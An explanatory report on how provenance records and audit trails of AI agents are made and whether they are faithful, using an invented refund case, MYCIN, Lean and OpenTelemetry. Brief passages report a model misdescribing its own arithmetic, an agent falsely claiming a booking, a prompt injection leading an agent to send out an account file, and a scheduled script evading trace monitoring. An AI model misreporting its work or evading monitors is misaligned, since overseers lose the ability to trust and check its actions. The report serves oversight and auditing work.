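# Provenance and Audit Trails for AI Outputs: How They Are Made and Whether They Are Faithful

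## Records of how an output was produced, and when they are faithful

A provenance record of an AI output lists the inputs and steps that produced it: the documents the system read, the calls it made to a model and other software, and the results those calls returned. An audit trail is a provenance record kept in time order so that another party can check it later. Businesses now let AI systems edit code, query databases and pay out money. When someone disputes one of these actions, the record is often the only evidence left, and it may not match what the system did.

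Both ideas are older than AI. In accounting, an audit trail is the set of documents that lead from a summary figure in a ledger back to the individual transactions. Computer security borrowed the term. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it strictly as a chronological record that lets someone reconstruct and examine the events around an operation, from start to result. A looser definition in the same entry covers only who accessed a system and what they did there.

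The word provenance came into computing through databases. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan recall in *Provenance in Databases* (2009) that people used to trust a database because someone responsible controlled it centrally. Once people freely copied and combined data across the internet, users needed its history to judge whether to trust a query result. Scientists who ran long computations had a similar problem, because they could not record every step by hand in a laboratory notebook. In 2013 the web standards body W3C published PROV, a shared vocabulary for such histories.

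AI researchers also use "provenance" for the origins of a model's training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) is about these origins, which are hard to trace because a trained model's parameters do not by default link back to the texts it was trained on. This section instead covers records that begin after training, when a finished model receives an input and produces an output.

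### Models and agents

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text with an integer ID, and as AI Engineer's *transformers and attention* points out, it need not be a whole word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the text "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The model computes a score for each: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A formula called the softmax turns the scores $u_i$ into probabilities,

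$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}},$$

which come to 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 when τ is 1. The software then draws one token at random with those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The setting τ is the temperature. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. The same input can therefore lead to different outputs on different occasions, and a record that holds only the input does not pin down what came out or how likely it was.

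A forward pass is one run of the model's arithmetic over its input. The arithmetic combines the input with the weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one request to the next. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* explains that they start out random and training repeatedly adjusts them on examples of text, so nobody picks their values. The activations, which are the intermediate results between the input and the scores, change with the input. Many models also generate reasoning text, called a chain-of-thought, before the answer. They generate it the same way, one token at a time, with each token becoming part of the input for the next.

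A model alone only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and from the platform (the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to users).

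The harness first assembles a context, which includes a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's input), the user's request, any documents retrieved by a search, and sometimes notes saved to memory in an earlier session. The model's output may contain a request for a tool, such as a database query, in a format the harness can parse. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. Some harnesses also start subagents, which are separate model runs with their own contexts that do part of the task and return a result. When a session grows too long for the model's input, the harness may replace the older part with a summary. United Nations University warns that this can hamper an audit when the summarising method is opaque or vendor-specific. After the replacement, the model works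 from a text that differs from the session's history, and an auditor who has only one of the two may misjudge what input the model received.

### A refund on day 34

Take an invented case, a refund assistant at an online shop. On 7 April a customer asks for their money back. By the time the assistant decides, its context holds four things besides the request:

| Item | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Refund policy | 30 days from purchase, or 90 days if the item is faulty |
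| Order record | Bought 4 March; the customer reports a fault |
| Staff memo | The customer has a large online following |
| Result from a date tool | 34 days since purchase |

The assistant approves the refund "because the item is faulty".

At 34 days, the ordinary refund window has closed, so the policy allows the refund only if there is a fault. The memo isn't a valid reason for any decision, but the harness put it in the context, and the model computed activations from it as well as from the rest of the context. A manager might reasonably want to know whether a customer without a following would have got the same answer.

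### Three records of the same run

The manager could ask for the execution log, a record of the steps outside the model. The harness writes this log, recording each model call with its input and output and each tool call with its arguments and result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists sources for these entries, including instructions, retrieval, tools, memory, the environment and messages between agents. For the refund, the log would contain the policy, the order record, the memo, the call to the date tool, the number 34 and the final message.

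Or the manager could ask for the assistant's reasons. The model gives these in text it generates, either in its chain-of-thought or in its self-report, which is what an agent tells the user about its work, usually in its final message. An execution log normally contains this text too, which causes confusion. Anthropic, for instance, defines a transcript as the complete record of a trial, including outputs, tool calls and reasoning. The log is good evidence that the model emitted the words "because the item is faulty", but not that the fault was the reason. Wang and colleagues make the same point about reasoning text in general, which the model emits and nobody obtains by observing the computation.

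An engineer with access to the model can in principle also record the computation itself by saving the activations of each forward pass. These form an enormous array of unlabelled numbers. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute, and its results can conflict with the model's own account of how it produced an output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, but then described carrying digits, the method taught at school.

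### Accurate, complete, causally relevant

In research on explaining models, an explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the output. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) takes this definition in part from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes as whether an explanation appears reasonable to people. For example, "because the item is faulty" is a highly plausible explanation.

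Auditors need a definition of "faithful" that covers logs as well as explanations. In this report, a record is faithful if it is accurate (what it lists happened), complete (it leaves out nothing that mattered) and causally relevant (the output depended on the steps it gives as reasons). A record can meet some of these criteria without meeting all of them.

A log can be complete but inaccurate. Suppose the refund log has an entry for every step, but a bug in the harness stores the date tool's result as 43 when the tool returned 34. Self-reports can also be inaccurate. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, and checking whether it did means looking for a reservation in the database.

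A record can be accurate but incomplete. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case involving SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a record that omitted both the reply and the rejection. Everything in the record was true, but a reader had no way to notice the gap. The researchers noticed it only because they kept a second log outside the harness.

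For the third property, suppose the assistant's account mentions the fault, the 34 days and the memo, and gives the fault as its reason. The customer did report a fault, and the account omits nothing. But if this assistant approves every request made within 90 days, whether or not there is a fault, the stated reason made no difference. Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether a stated step matters by replacing it with its negation and checking whether the answer stays the same.

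An output depends counterfactually on an input or step if changing that input or step would have changed the output or its likelihood. Testing for this dependence is the best way to judge causal relevance, but it can miss inputs that contributed, a problem database researchers know well. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a travel portal queried for agencies that offer boat tours. The result includes BayTours, which has one boat tour to Santa Cruz and another to Monterey. Both tours contributed, because the query matched both, but either would have been enough. BayTours stays in the result if only one is deleted, so a test that removes one input at a time would suggest that neither tour mattered.

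*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this idea computable. It inserts text Δ into the input, then sets $I = 1$ if the decision changes and 0 if not, and $M = 1$ if the explanation mentions Δ and 0 if not. The explanation is faithful if $M = I$, meaning that it mentions Δ if and only if Δ changed the decision. When Δ is the staff memo, an explanation fails if it omits a memo that changed the decision or cites one that had no effect. A related metric is the correlation between $I$ and $M$ across a dataset.

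Some researchers would not make completeness part of the definition of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation in words compresses the process behind it and cannot be expected to include every influence, so one that omits a cue from the prompt may be incomplete without being unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes instead that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that criterion, "because the item is faulty" could score fairly well even if the memo had changed the decision, provided that most customers have no such memo on file. That is fine for many users of explanations, but it is a serious defect in an audit, because auditors are often looking for the rare influence that goes unmentioned.

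The objection is fair against an extreme reading of "complete", since no record can include everything. Barez and colleagues require a chain-of-thought to include only the causally important factors, not every internal computation. They also list soundness, meaning logically correct reasoning, but concede that a model can reason badly and that a faithful account would then contain bad reasoning, so soundness is better left out. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to replace a yes-or-no notion of faithfulness with a graded one. This suits audits too, because it is more useful to know that a log is accurate but has a gap at step six than to know that it is "unfaithful".

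### Integrity and correctness

People who sell or specify audit trails often talk about integrity, which means that nobody has changed the record since it was written. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists evidence integrity as only one of five dimensions of auditability, alongside others such as whether an auditor can recover the agent's actions and attribute responsibility for them. Dai and colleagues tested a hash chain in aider, another coding harness. Each entry in a hash chain carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the entries before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. They then made the harness falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the records had not been changed after they were written.

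Whether a log is faithful doesn't depend on whether the output was right. The order record contains a customer's report of a fault, but nobody at the shop has looked at the item. If the item works, the refund was a mistake, but a log in which the assistant read the report and approved the refund is still faithful. If the item is faulty, the policy allows the refund whatever the assistant's reason for granting it, so a manager who checks only decisions against policy will find nothing wrong, even if the log misstates that reason.

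### What could show whether the memo mattered

If the execution log is complete and the memo is not in it, the memo did not reach the model in this run and cannot have affected the decision. Here the memo is in the log, so it could have. Wang and colleagues write that a log records what happened, but working out what depended on what takes further work. They also distinguish influence from support. A tool output can change a decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. The fault report supports the refund. The memo may have influenced the decision, but the log would look the same if it had not.

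The assistant's text does not mention the memo. A model that ignored the memo would produce that text, but a model that approved the refund because of the memo might produce it too. If a chain-of-thought mentioned the memo, that would be worth investigating, but it would still be only the model's own account of its decision.

Any effect the memo had came through the activations, so someone who can access and interpret them has the evidence. A shop that rents its model from another company usually can't access them, but it can run a cruder test by deleting the memo from the logged inputs and running the assistant again. Because of sampling, it would have to do this many times with the memo and many times without, and compare how often each version approves. Even then, the test could miss the memo's effect, because the fault and the memo might each be enough to produce the approval without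 the other, like the two boat tours.

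## Systems whose record is the computation itself

The refund assistant's log cannot show whether the staff memo affected the decision, because a neural network's activations produced that decision. Rule-based programs avoid this problem. People write the rules, and software called an interpreter applies them one at a time. If the interpreter records each rule as it applies it, along with the facts the rule used, the resulting list is the computation. Unless the recording has a bug, the list is faithful, and nobody needs an experiment to confirm this.

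### MYCIN's history tree

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers began in 1972, advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge was a set of if-then rules obtained from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) gives Rule 009 as an example: if an organism is Gram-negative (it fails to hold a certain dye) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

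The interpreter worked backwards from a goal, a method known as backward chaining. To identify an organism, it tried every rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity. When a rule's condition depended on a fact the program did not have, finding that fact became a new goal, which the interpreter pursued by trying other rules or asking the physician. As it went, it built a "history tree" in which each node held a goal and what the program had done to reach it, including which rules had succeeded, which had failed, and why. The interpreter placed each new goal below the rule that had required it.

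Physicians could query this tree during a consultation. In one published example, MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program goes up one level in the tree and prints Rule 037. Three of that rule's conditions already hold, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule will assign the organism to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW goes down the tree. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 027. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

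MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the only rule that could have led to that conclusion, Rule 033, and reported that the rule requires a round organism and this one was rod-shaped. The refund assistant's log can't provide this kind of explanation because it doesn't list the conditions under which the assistant would have refused.

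Part of MYCIN's explanations did not come from the record. Scott and colleagues wrote their knowledge of how the interpreter behaves into the explanation routines by hand, rather than trying to have the program read the interpreter's code. If a programmer had changed the interpreter without updating those routines, MYCIN could have given a wrong reason for not trying a rule, even with an accurate history tree.

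### The refund as three rules

The shop could replace its assistant with a program of this kind:

| Rule | If | Then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | The purchase was at most 30 days ago | Approve |
| R2 | The item is faulty, and the purchase was at most 90 days ago | Approve |
| R3 | The customer reports a fault | The item is faulty |

For the request on 7 April, the trace would look like this:

```
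goal: approve the refund?
  try R1
    days since purchase <= 30?   date tool: 34        no
  R1 failed at condition 1
  try R2
    item is faulty?
      try R3
        customer reports a fault?  order record: yes  yes
      R3 succeeded
    days since purchase <= 90?   already known: 34    yes
  R2 succeeded
result: approve
```

The manager can now tell from reading the three rules that the memo had no effect, because none of them has a condition about the customer's following. The fault report did have an effect, because without it R3 fails, then R2 fails, and the program refuses the refund. If the purchase had been only 20 days old, either R1 or R2 alone would have been enough, as with the two boat tours, and a reader could see that from the rules too.

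The trace also shows that the program relies on the customer's claim that the item is faulty. The assistant's phrase "because the item is faulty" leaves this out.

### What the trace left unexplained

If the manager then asks why faulty items get 90 days, or why the shop takes the customer's word, the trace doesn't contain the reason. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, describes running into the same limit while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule withheld the antibiotic tetracycline from children under eight, because the drug builds up in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. No rule mentioned this reason, so neither WHY nor HOW could display it.

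Strategy was also hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. A rule about alcoholic patients checked for meningitis first, then for a bacterial cause, then that the patient was over 17, and only then for alcoholism. Although the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, in MYCIN it determined which goals the program pursued first and which questions the physician saw. The rule checked age before alcoholism because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics, which made the alcoholism question pointless for them. A student could see this order in the trace but not the reason for it. The order of the rules themselves had no medical reason, since MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order.

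None of this makes the trace unfaithful, because MYCIN never reasoned about teeth. A trace that mentioned them would have been a less accurate record of the run. Even physicians who believed and followed a rule often couldn't tell Clancey why it was correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. An explanation that works well for students can also be false. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited that picture. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, went further and called such justifications post-hoc design rationales. They help people later understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but they do not prove the rule correct.

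One remedy is to make the missing knowledge part of the computation. Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's rules as NEOMYCIN, in which general strategies, such as considering common causes before unusual ones, became separate rules. Swartout (1983) did something similar for medical justification in *XPLAIN*, using a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. The original version could print its steps in English, but some were bookkeeping that was likely to confuse a physician, and others set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 without giving a medical reason. The programmer knew the reason, but the code ran without it. Swartout compares such a program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

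XPLAIN therefore had a second program, an automatic programmer, write the advisor. It used a model of medical causes and a set of general principles. In the model, for example, low potassium and high digitalis both make it more likely that other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker. One principle was to give less of a drug when the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. The automatic programmer searched the model for such conditions, found low potassium and high calcium, wrote a check for each, and recorded how it had derived them. When a physician asked why the advisor needed the potassium level, the system used that record to print the causal chain from low potassium to a dangerous heart rhythm.

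This answer is still a trace, but it records how the program was written. It can't become inconsistent with the code, as explanations typed in by hand can, because the same process produced the code. But the trace can't justify the facts and principles people supplied, so XPLAIN could explain why the advisor checks potassium but not why anyone should believe the causal model.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, dropped the requirement that an explanation follow the system's trace. They argued that explanations at the time were little more than lists of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it. A useful explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information from outside it, so producing one is a separate problem. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task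 in Problem Solving*, compares this to the way human experts explain their work. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from related knowledge, such as textbooks. Wick even suggests that if a program's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation could substitute a different one that is easier to understand.

That may well be the best thing to show a physician who has to decide whether to accept advice. But it would be misleading as an audit record, for the same reason as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried digits to add 36 and 59. A system can serve both physicians and auditors if it keeps the trace and marks which parts of an explanation come from it. In the refund example, "You reported a fault within 90 days" comes from the trace, but "We take customers' word because inspecting returns costs too much" does not, even if it is true and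 is what the customer most wants to know.

### Programs written by a model

People must write every rule in a rule-based program and put each case into the program's vocabulary. Language models can do some of that work. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model translates each question into a program, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program to get the answer. The method was meant to fix a problem with standard chain-of-thought, where the answer need not follow from the reasoning before it. In one of the paper's examples, a model using standard chain-of-thought answers a maths problem with 0, although 0 never appears in its reasoning.

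Their method has two stages. Given a question about 3 cars in a car park and 2 more arriving, the model writes out smaller questions (how many cars at the start, how many arrive, how many in total), notes which depend on which, and quotes the words that support each. Between these comments it writes Python code. The interpreter runs the code and gets 5. For the refund, the model might write this:

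```python
days = 34        # from the date tool
faulty = True    # the customer reports a fault
approve = days <= 30 or (faulty and days <= 90)
```

The interpreter sets `approve` to `True`. If someone changes the second line to `False`, the result becomes `False`, so the answer depends on the fault as the code indicates. The record of the steps from the program to the answer is as good as MYCIN's.

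But the model had read the memo before it wrote the second line. For a customer without a following, it might have written `faulty = False` and commented that nobody had confirmed the fault. That program would run just as faithfully and refuse the refund. Lyu and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not claim the translation stage is interpretable. The comments also may not match the code, because nothing in the main experiments forced them to agree and a Python interpreter ignores comments.

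The model may also supply facts during translation. To determine whether a pear would sink in water, it first states the densities of pears and water in words, then turns them into statements for a logic program. The program compares the two densities but cannot detect whether either is wrong. With the models of the time, the method was more accurate than the usual chain-of-thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with a relative gain of 6.3% on maths word problems and 21.4% on a test of family relationships.

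*Logic-LM* (2023) uses the same division of labour, with a solver that may chain backwards through rules as MYCIN did. It describes the reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct. That condition mixes up the accuracy of the solver's record with the accuracy of the formulation, which an auditor should keep separate. The solver's steps accurately record how it got from the formulation to the answer, even when the formulation misrepresents the user's question. In the last step, a model or a set of rules puts the solver's result back into ordinary language, and a model could garble it.

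Some more recent work drops the solver. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) prompts a model to define predicates and variables, translate the question into symbols, solve it step by step in that notation, and state the answer. The output can look like a program trace, but the model itself works every step. Nothing guarantees that the answer follows from the symbols, so the text needs the same testing as any other chain-of-thought.

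Current agents often write and run code as one tool among several, and some tools record the run in detail. The trace command in ilo, a small programming language intended for AI agents to write, outputs a line with the value of each variable after every statement. In its sample run on the inputs 3 and 4, the first line has `a` equal to 7 and the next has `b` equal to 14. Such a trace covers the program but not the final message that the agent usually writes afterward, in which the model can misreport a result that the program computed correctly. Lyu and colleagues avoided this by making the program's output the answer.

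### Splitting a task into separate calls

Some questions, such as whether a customer's email describes a fault, can't be reduced to code, so a model has to answer them. A developer can still limit what the model sees at each step. This is part of the idea behind factored cognition, in which people or models solve a large task by working separately on small pieces of it. The research organisation Ought (2022) released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a Python library for such programs, with a tutorial on factored cognition. Ought hoped to advance process-based supervision, which means overseeing the steps a system takes instead of only its final results. According to the library's entry in the Python package index (PyPI, *Interactive Composition Explorer*), a developer can have people, models or both carry out the steps, and can inspect the execution trace in a browser.

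In the refund example, one model call could receive only the customer's message and say whether it reports a fault, yes or no. A second could receive only the policy and return the time limit for faulty items. Ordinary code would then compare that limit with 34 days. Neither call receives the memo, so the memo cannot affect the result. The manager can confirm this from the recorded inputs without knowing anything about activations.

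The developer still can't see how each call arrived at its answer, but can limit what could have influenced it, as long as the pieces stay separate. If the call that judges the fault also receives the memo, its answer can carry the memo's influence into later steps, though a yes-or-no answer leaves less room for this than a paragraph does. If the last step is another model call that sees the whole case again, the model may ignore the earlier answers, and the tree of calls in the trace viewer would then misrepresent what the decision depended on.

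### Proofs checked in Lean

A formal proof gives a reader grounds to accept a result without knowing how anyone found it. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A human or AI writes a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of logic from the axioms and what came before. Each step applies a stated rule, as in a MYCIN trace, but the steps need not be the ones by which anyone reached the result.

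Take the theorem that 8,051 is not a prime number. The proof can consist of the numbers 83 and 97, which the kernel multiplies. One author might have found them by trying each prime in turn, with 22 failures before reaching 83. Another might have noticed that

$$8051 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90-7)(90+7).$$

Both could submit the same proof, and it would contain neither the failures nor the insight.

Checking proofs with Lean's kernel saves the most work when an AI system produces them faster than people can read them. If a proof is written only in ordinary mathematical prose, someone has to follow the whole argument and may miss a small error such as a wrong sign, while the kernel rejects a step that depends on such an error.

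Lean's kernel verifies a theorem only as written in the code, so a reader still has to check that the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, match the claim the author makes in words. Readers also have to check a *Logic-LM* formulation against the user's question.

A proof also does not show how often the search failed. If a model tried a hundred problems and solved ten, someone reading the ten proofs could not tell that it had failed on ninety others. A mathematician who suspected that the model had borrowed an idea from an unpublished draft would need the record of its run, because borrowing an idea does not affect a proof's validity. Cryptographic methods can certify that a particular model ran, but that certificate is separate from the mathematical proof.

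In the refund example, such a certificate would be a short derivation from the shop's three rules and the order record. It would be valid whether or not the memo had influenced the assistant.

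## Capturing the steps of an AI agent

MYCIN's interpreter could build its history tree as it worked, since every rule passed through it. No single part of an agent handles every step, because the harness assembles the input, a model on a provider's servers produces the output, and the tools are separate programs, some on other machines. Developers therefore have to choose where to put a recorder, and each location produces a different log of the same run. The recorder can sit inside the harness, at a gateway between the agent and the model or tools, or in the operating system that runs the local programs.

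*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares 16 ways of logging by where, what and how they record. "Where" can mean the whole run, single calls to models or tools, or exchanges between agents and other components. "What" covers the agents involved and their state, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. "How" separates recorders built into the harness from those that intercept traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway or the operating system.

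### Recording inside the harness

Most recorders are part of the harness. They usually use a wrapper, a function that is called in place of another. When the harness calls a tool, it calls the wrapper, which records the time and the arguments, runs the tool, records the result and returns it. Many frameworks also offer callbacks, which are functions that the developer supplies and the framework runs whenever a model or tool call starts or ends.

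AgentTrace, a research system by AlSayyad and colleagues, automatically adds logging to an agent's code. According to Wang, Sun and colleagues, it inspects a Python program, wraps the agent's public methods, and logs their arguments and return values, along with the model calls and any reasoning text the agent exposes. The wider practice of monitoring agents is called AgentOps, which is also the title of a 2024 paper by Dong and colleagues on what developers should trace.

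The main burden of capturing an agent's steps is labour. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) lists the work for each new framework: finding places to attach the recorder, matching the framework's operations to standard field names, testing the result, and maintaining it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work while engineers review their plan and code.

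A recorder inside the harness also shares the harness's faults. In SWE-agent, the same program that rejected a reply also kept the record, and it left the reply out.

### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its own activity. In its model, a span is one timed operation, with an ID, a name, start and end times, a status, a set of named fields, and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. All the spans that follow from one request share a trace ID and form a trace. If a program calls another machine, it can send the trace ID and its own span ID with the request, so that the other machine's spans join the same trace.

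Ordinary spans would show only that the harness sent a web request that took three seconds. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds standard names for the important details of a model call, such as the model and its temperature, and defines spans for searches and tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span for the agent's whole run, with fields for the agent's name and version.

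OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording AI activity are not yet final. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reports that they were still labelled "Development" on 4 December. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field name `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and the project tells older recorders to keep emitting the old names by default. An auditor who searches logs from a long period for only one name may therefore miss some records without getting an error.

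### The refund as a span tree

For the refund on 7 April, the tree could look like this:

```
trace 4b1e                         id  parent  start       end
invoke_agent refund-assistant      01  none    10:15:02.0  10:15:07.4
  retrieval customer-files         02  01      10:15:02.1  10:15:02.3
  chat model-a                     03  01      10:15:02.4  10:15:04.0
  execute_tool days_since          04  01      10:15:04.1  10:15:04.2
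  chat model-a                     05  01      10:15:04.3  10:15:07.3
```

The first model call ends with a request for the date tool, and the second with the approval. The main fields are below.

| Span | Field | Value | Recorded by default? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01 | Agent version | 2.3 | Yes |
| 04 | Tool name | days_since | Yes |
| 04 | Arguments | 4 March | No |
| 04 | Result | 34 | No |
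| 05 | Model requested | model-a | Yes |
| 05 | Model that responded | model-a-0312 | Yes |
| 05 | Temperature | 0.7 | Yes |
| 05 | System instructions | The assistant's standing orders and the refund policy | No |
| 05 | Input messages | The request, the order record, the staff memo, the model's tool request and the result 34 | No |
| 05 | Tool definitions | What days_since does and what it accepts | No |
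| 05 | Output messages | Approval "because the item is faulty" | No |

With the default settings, the manager would learn which model ran, at what temperature and for how long, and that it used a date tool. The trace would omit the number 34, the final message and the memo. Such a trace complies with the conventions and can help an engineer find a slow step, but the manager can't use it to answer their question.

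OpenTelemetry uses this default because prompts and outputs are often large and often contain personal data, and people allowed to see performance figures are not always allowed to read customers' messages. For live systems, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference in the span. An audit then depends on both stores keeping their data long enough.

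A trace can have other gaps even when content recording is turned on. Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces, and the software may decide which to keep when a span starts, before anyone knows that a customer will dispute the refund. A single span should cover a model call and all its automatic retries, so if the provider rejects the first attempt and accepts the second, the span's duration includes both, but the attempts don't get separate model-call spans.

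A parent link shows only which span started another. Spans 02 to 05 all have 01 as their parent because the agent's run started each of them. The tree does not show that the number 34 went from the tool into the second model call. A reader can find that in the input messages, or in typed links if someone has added them.

Token counts provide an easy way to check whether a log is complete. If the stored messages come to about 2,000 tokens and the provider counted 10,000, most of the input is missing from the log. But Holloran points out that providers count differently. Many cache the part of an input that repeats from call to call, and OpenAI's count includes cached tokens while Anthropic's `input_tokens` excludes them. For a 10,000-token input with 8,000 tokens cached, Anthropic's field would contain 2,000. Under the conventions, the recorded count should include cached tokens, so the recorder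 has to add them back. Otherwise, a log missing 8,000 tokens of input could pass the check.

### The user's prompt and the model's input

The customer's prompt was one line asking for a refund. The model's input in span 05 was much longer, and the customer wrote hardly any of it. A file of user prompts is therefore an incomplete log of what went into the model, though many people would call it a log. An auditor who had only the prompts would not find the memo, and might wrongly conclude that it could not have affected the decision.

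OpenTelemetry's conventions divide the input into system instructions, messages and tool definitions, and an auditor needs all three to rebuild it. The stored version may still differ from the one the harness sent, because OpenTelemetry allows recorders to filter or truncate messages. It also allows a company to run its own code on the content before the span stores it, for instance to remove names. These changes protect customers, but an auditor needs to know about them.

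When a harness shortens a conversation, what the log contains depends on where the developer put the wrapper. Suppose the harness replaces the first thirty of forty messages between a customer and the assistant with a summary. A wrapper around the function that receives the customer's messages records everything the customer wrote, but the model received only the summary and the last ten messages. If the customer wrote "it leaks, though I may have overfilled it" and this was summarized as "customer reports a leak", the log contains a doubt that was missing from the model's input when it made its decision.

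A wrapper around the last function before the request leaves the harness would record the shortened version. An auditor needs both the original and the shortened version. If a model wrote the summary, that model call was also a step in the run and should have its own span.

### Recording at a gateway

A company can configure its agents to send model calls through a gateway, a server that forwards them to the provider and returns the replies. Some gateways also relay tool calls. Boyu Wang, writing for a company that sells a gateway, says it can record the model requested, the model that served the request, response times, errors, token counts, routing and cost. The gateway receives each request after the harness has shortened it, so it can also store the text actually sent.

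A gateway reduces engineering work because one recorder can serve every team's agents. Its log also doesn't depend on the harness's recording code. If a bug made the harness store the date tool's 34 as 43, the gateway's copy of the second model call would still contain 34, and comparing the two logs would expose the error. A gateway would also have received the reply that SWE-agent left out.

Boyu Wang acknowledges that a gateway does not produce a complete trace of an agent. Planning code, searches and tools that run locally never pass through it, and neither do model calls that a program sends directly to a provider. In the refund case, its log would contain the memo as part of the model's input, but not the search that found it. The gateway also keeps all the content that does pass through it in one place, which makes it a sensitive store. The same company's product can strip inputs and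 outputs from the traces it exports, but those traces then lack the same content that OpenTelemetry omits by default.

### Recording in the operating system

Suppose the refund assistant can run shell commands and runs `python refund.py 7731`. The harness records the command and whatever the script prints, perhaps just "done". If the script also changed three files and contacted two servers, the harness doesn't record that. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main weakness of recording inside the application, because an agent can bypass the recording with a single shell command.

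The operating system does handle those actions. On Linux, a program has to go through the kernel (here the core of the operating system, not Lean's proof checker) to start another program, open a file or make a network connection. With a technology called eBPF, an administrator can load small programs into the running kernel and have them run whenever a chosen event occurs. AgentSight uses eBPF to record these actions. It also attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic, so it can copy requests to the model before they are encrypted and replies after they are decrypted. The developer doesn't have to change the agent's code.

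AgentSight then has to match the two resulting streams, one of model text and one of system events. It keeps the events from processes descended from the agent's process. It links an event to a model reply if the event follows within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if a filename, address or command from the reply appears in the event. A second language model checks the combined trace for anything suspicious. In one test, hidden instructions in a web page led a coding agent to send an outside server a system file listing user accounts. AgentSight captured the chain from the page to the transfer, merging 521 events into 37.

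A background job that opens a file 200 milliseconds after an unrelated reply would fall inside the window, so Zheng and colleagues go too far when they write that these signals "definitively establish" which reply caused which action.

Matching by process and time also fails for delayed actions. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script and adds an entry for it to the system's job schedule. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to an attacker. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent's process, and an hour is far outside AgentSight's time window. A harness log would record the file writes but nothing that happened afterwards.

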